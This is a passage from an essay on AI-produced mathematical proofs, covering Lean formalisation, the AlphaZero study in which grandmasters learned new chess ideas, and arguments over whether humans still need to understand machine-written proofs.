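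Something similar happened to a longer human proof in November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months reading a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. About eight hours after the draft went online, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad may already have known about some of them.

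A reader can combine the two kinds of checking. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he lets an AI system formalise a proof when he only wants to know quickly whether it is correct. When he wants to explore how an argument fits together, he guides the definitions and statements himself. He thinks the deepest understanding comes from formalising a theorem carefully by hand, because that forces a person to find the best way to state it.

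### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Mathematicians often compare their situation to that of chess players. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes a mathematician who called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Chess also offers a small test of whether experts can learn from a machine that has surpassed them.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept only the ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from example positions and that seemed to be missing from top human games.

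Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated the ideas. After seeing AlphaZero's moves for the same positions, they tried new positions based on the same ideas, and all four did better than they had at first. This result is encouraging but weak. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. There was also no comparison group, so practice could explain part of the gain.

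Before asking experts to study a proof, a laboratory could give it to a weaker AI model and test whether the model then solves related problems better than it did without the proof. Proofs that helped the model would go to people first. Because this test selects proofs that improve understanding, it could work even on a proof that is certainly correct, where a risk score is useless. It might still miss ideas that help people but not machines.

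### Whether machines can do the understanding too

If AI systems can explain proofs and reuse the ideas in them, people may not need to understand the proofs. Moshkovitz already needed AI help to read the Unique Games paper, and AI systems helped write Rubinstein's guide. Within five days of the Riemann proof's release, someone had produced a version about 150 times shorter. Aaronson concedes that anyone happy to let AI both understand and apply new ideas has less reason to insist on human understanding.

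Fukui answers that an AI system may well write an excellent account of the Riemann proof, but that this is not enough until people can use the ideas. If the goal of mathematics is human understanding, as Thurston thought, this is true almost by definition. Someone who only wants more theorems won't accept it, because one AI system could learn from another's proof even if no person understood it.

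A more practical answer is that people still have to decide what the machines should work on and whether a formal statement matches what they meant. The sealed cavity in Euler's cube shows how much knowledge of the subject that can take. People also have to notice when a machine's explanation is wrong. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) asks two or three other models to attack a promising argument, but then reads it critically himself because the models' errors are not independent.

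AI systems may also share habits of reasoning that make their explanations less useful to people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs cited earlier results that were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those cited in the human proofs. This comparison doesn't measure how hard a proof is to follow, so it is only weak evidence that the style of AI proofs makes them difficult for people.

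The chess experiment suggests a better way to judge a machine's explanation. One group of mathematicians could read an AI-written guide to a proof while another group learns only that the theorem is true. Both groups could then try a new problem that requires the same idea. If those who read the guide do no better than the others, the guide has not given them much understanding, however clear it seemed.
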